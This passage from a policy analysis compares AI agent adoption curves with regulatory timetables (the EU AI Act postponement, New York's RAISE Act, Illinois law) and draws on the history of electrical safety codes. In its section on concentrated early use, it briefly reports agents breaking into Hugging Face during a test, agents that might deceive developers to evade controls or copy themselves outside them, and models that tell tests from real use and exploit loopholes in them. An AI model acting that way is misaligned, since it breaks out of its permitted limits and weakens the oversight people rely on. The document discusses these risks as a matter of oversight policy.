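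Another gap in the audits is that a developer with an undemanding safety framework can pass, however good the auditors are. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether a company complies with its own standards.

Liability law is slow, but it partly makes up for this by being general. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares in November 2022, without needing a special law on AI. Courts can probably handle many errors by agents in the same way. Cases in which one company's agent makes a bad deal with another's will be harder, since there may be no obvious mistake by either company.

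### The precedent of electrical safety

Electricity is a good earlier case because it was dangerous from the start and its safety rules are well documented. Edison began selling power in New York in 1882. That year the city's fire insurers issued rules for electric lighting, and engineers in London published theirs. Other American insurers and trade groups then wrote their own, and by 1895 the country had five competing codes. Their sponsors met in 1896 and agreed on a single National Electrical Code, published in 1897.

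Testing developed alongside the rules. In 1893 insurers sent the engineer William Merrill to Chicago to inspect the wiring of the World's Fair, where electric light was the main attraction and a fire hazard. The next year Merrill opened a laboratory in the city with a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies electrical goods.

A common code thus came 15 years after the first sales of power, but still well before electricity was in wide use. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of factory power in 1899 and passed half around 1918, about 20 years after the code. About 8 per cent of American homes had electricity in 1907, and half had it around 1925, about 28 years after the code.

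The code took effect gradually because it was a model text that became law only where a city or state adopted it, and someone then had to inspect the wiring. But the main work of agreeing on rules was finished while electricity was still rare.

Insurers had good reason to move quickly on electrical safety because they paid for fire damage, and they could refuse to cover a building with bad wiring. Insurers could play the same role for AI agents, but they need records of past losses to set premiums, and companies seldom publish them.

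Two other differences make the precedent less reassuring. Wiring that passed a test in 1897 stayed the same for decades, but a company may replace the model inside an agent several times a year. A faulty model can also fail in thousands of firms at once, whereas a faulty wire burned down one building. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert warn in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary of a 2025 symposium at Oxford, that companies in many sectors rely on a few suppliers whose models share the same weaknesses. Electrical engineers could learn from a long series of small accidents, but people overseeing agents may not have that chance.

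### Legal timetables beside adoption

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Its strictest general duties, which include logging, human oversight and risk management, cover "high-risk" systems. These are either standalone systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or safety components of products such as medical devices. The duties for standalone systems were to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for safety components to 2 August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the original deadline.

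Two American states, New York and Illinois, start earlier. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois's law has the same thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

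The next table compares these dates with the S-curves calculated earlier for large organisations that scale agents and for American workers who use generative AI every day.

| Date | What starts | Large organisations that scale agents | American workers who use AI daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for the EU's standalone high-risk duties | 43% | 15% |
| 1 January 2027 | Incident reports in New York and Illinois | 49% | 16% |
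| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for standalone high-risk systems | 62% | 20% |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois safety frameworks and audits | 63% | 21% |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems in products | 71% | 24% |

These figures are rough, and neither column describes Europe alone. They suggest that the EU's postponement will let agents spread from about four in ten large organisations to about six in ten before the duties begin. Daily use, a better guide to how much people depend on AI, would rise by only 5 or 6 percentage points. The EU's rules should still take effect early in the growth of heavy use, as the electrical code did.

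However, the rules will cover only part of what agents do. An agent that screens job applicants is a high-risk system, but one that writes software or orders office supplies usually is not. The American laws regulate the companies that build the most advanced models but place no duties on the firms that buy agents from them.

A start date also does not guarantee enforcement. National authorities received their powers on 2 August 2026, but they can act only once member states have set them up, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. New York opened its online portal for developers on 10 November 2026. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That left the unit about six weeks to prepare.

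Fines may be too small to matter much. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached $20 billion by the end of 2025, and $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that.

### Concentrated early use

Slow diffusion gives regulators time when harm grows with the number of users. Suppose each firm that uses agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one accident a year is about 1 per cent with 100 firms and 63 per cent with 10,000. Regulators of banks, hospitals or employers, who deal mostly with risks of this kind, can use the years when adoption is spreading to train inspectors and learn from the first failures.

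The calculation changes if a few organisations have much more capable agents than everyone else. Suppose five AI companies use such agents for their own research, and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of losing control of them. The chance of at least one failure is then about 5 per cent a year, even if no other firm uses an agent.

These figures are invented, but agent use really is concentrated. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff use its agent Codex, while hardly any individual ChatGPT users do. Developers also use new models internally before they sell them. How quickly ordinary firms adopt agents therefore doesn't show how much time there is to oversee agents inside AI companies.

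In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, so no adoption survey would have counted them. METR, which measures time horizons, concluded in 2026 that monitoring inside at least one leading AI company was probably weaker than public evidence suggested.

The new state laws may not have required a report on the break-in. Illinois counts an incident as critical if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in involved none of these, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It clearly fits the definition of a control incident in the guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA, which also covers near-misses, but that guidance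 is voluntary.

Every three months, Illinois also requires large developers to send its emergency management agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is probably the most useful provision for overseeing agents that the public cannot buy. Its weakness is that developers write the assessments themselves.

The EU has a similar problem. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and how they have changed their safety practices since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil society groups and several researchers have urged EU leaders to go further and build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results.

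Even good inspections can be out of date. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that agents can complete will become about 1.8 times as long in a quarter and ten times as long in a year. An annual audit could therefore approve controls that a company designed for much weaker agents. At that rate, horizons would grow 32-fold in the eighteen months between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audits. Auditors would have to check an AI developer's controls whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable model, as well as once a year.

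Slow adoption by other firms gives no extra time to prevent harms that a single deployment can cause, such as an agent helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Incident reports come too late to prevent the first such event, so prevention depends on tests and restrictions that are in place before anyone uses the system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that these tests have become less reliable because models can more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

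### Differences between countries

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, within nine months of ChatGPT's release. China could move so fast partly because it already had an internet regulator and a register of algorithms. The rules cover services that companies offer to the public in China, but not a company's internal use of its own models.

The EU chose one detailed law for all sectors and needs authorities in 27 countries to enforce it. CMS, a law firm, attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up those authorities. The extra 16 months will help only if member states use them to hire and train people. Companies that deploy some high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft form for this assessment until 15 January 2027, so companies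 will have less than eleven months with the final version before the duty begins.

Britain relies mainly on existing sector regulators to oversee AI. Participants in a symposium summarised by Simon and colleagues thought this makes rules more relevant and flexible, but that each regulator has to build its own expertise and some will do so much faster than others. For example, a financial regulator with its own technical staff may be ready years before a small licensing body.

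The United States has no general federal law on AI agents, so its binding rules come from states such as California, New York and Illinois. These laws came quickly partly because they built on what developers already did. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Illinois counts a developer's existing published model description as a transparency report if it contains the required details.

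AI agents can reach low-income countries before any official there has the job of overseeing them, the reverse of what happened with mobile phones. Nigeria set up its telecoms regulator in 1992, nine years before its first digital mobile network opened. Operators needed a licence, so the government had a say before service began. An AI agent needs no licence or mast, and people can use it through a browser as soon as a company abroad releases it.

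Light use limits how much harm these agents can do at first. If a clinic uses an agent for an hour a week, a mistake affects few patients, and staff who still do most of the work by hand can notice it.

That protection covers only a country's own use of agents. An agent running elsewhere can still attack a bank in a country with hardly any agents. Low use at home therefore gives a country no extra time to prepare for attacks from abroad, and poorer countries may also have fewer security staff to respond.

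Poor countries can save some time by using other countries' rules and tests. Countries that electrified late did not have to invent their own wiring rules, and a government can likewise decide to accept only agents that have passed tests in a country it trusts. The government would still need people to handle complaints and to check that companies use the approved versions. Foreign testers may also overlook local problems, such as an agent's errors in a language that few of its developers speak.

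### Does oversight slow adoption?

Companies often treat oversight as a cost. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that European banks welcomed the postponement of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates these systems and that the amendment delayed the rules without fixing this. Speakers at the Oxford symposium pointed out that requiring a person to approve each step can remove most of the benefit of an agent.

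The opposite claim is that firms hold back because they cannot trust agents, and that oversight would reassure them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* reflects this view in its official aim of ensuring that agents are "widely adopted with confidence". Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. Surveys in 2026 found that many firms insisted on human review of agents' work, often after failures that customers had noticed.

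Both claims can be true, each for different uses. Suppose an agent would save a bank $1 million a year, and the bank estimates a 10 per cent chance of a failure each year. Rules requiring independent tests would reduce that chance to 3 per cent and cost the bank $200,000 a year.

| Cost of a failure | Yearly gain without the rules | Yearly gain with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | $500,000 |
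| $1 million | $900,000 | $770,000 |

If a failure would cost $10 million, the expected loss of $1 million cancels the benefit, so the bank has no reason to adopt the agent until the rules exist. If a failure would cost $1 million, the bank would adopt the agent anyway, and the rules would only reduce its gain. Oversight therefore makes agents more worth adopting when mistakes are expensive, but it is a burden when they are cheap.

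Banks could pay for such tests without any law, but if a thousand banks each tested the same agent, they would repeat the same work. A shared test that they all trust is much cheaper, which is why Merrill's laboratory was useful to insurers who could each have hired their own engineers.

The available data are not enough to determine how large either effect is, because the comparisons of AI use in Europe and the United States mostly cover assistants, and the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

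The postponement allows a better test. If the prospect of rules was holding firms back, European use of AI in hiring and credit scoring should now grow faster, relative to unregulated uses, than it did before July 2026. If firms were waiting for clear standards, growth in those uses should pick up only after the standards appear. The test requires surveys that measure each use separately, and governments would have to start them before the duties begin.

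### Starting before take-off

History only partly supports another worry, that a slow start makes governments complacent and leaves them unprepared when adoption takes off. Insurers agreed on the electrical code when electric motors were rare. European telecoms administrations began work on the GSM mobile standard in 1982, when hardly anyone had a mobile phone, and had it ready for the digital networks of the early 1990s.

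Recent events do not fit the claim well either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than a year before ChatGPT existed. New York and Illinois passed their laws when only about a fifth of American firms used AI. The EU postponed the Act's duties because standards and authorities were not ready, not because it thought AI was spreading slowly.

Complacency is more likely where early failures are hard to see. Electrical fires were public, and insurers counted the losses. An agent that corrupts a company's records may leave no trace outside the firm. New York has exempted its incident reports from its public records law, and Illinois will publish an anonymous summary of incidents, but only from 2029. Without such information, a government could easily assume that there are few problems because it sees few reports.

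The S-curve shows how much warning take-off gives before a technology is widely used. Electric motors took about 15 years to go from 10 to 50 per cent of American factory power. The same rise would take 3.7 years at the speed at which large organisations are starting to scale agents, and 2.2 years at the speed at which hybrid corn spread in Iowa.

The EU's standards bodies needed three years and five months to produce their first standard for high-risk AI. A government that waits until a tenth of the firms in a sector use agents would therefore have barely enough time to write one standard before half of them do, and none left to train inspectors in it. Large organisations have already passed the one-tenth mark. In sectors that have hardly begun to use agents, such as much of manufacturing, regulators can still start by writing standards and training inspectors, which take longest, and leave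 reporting duties, which take months, until later.
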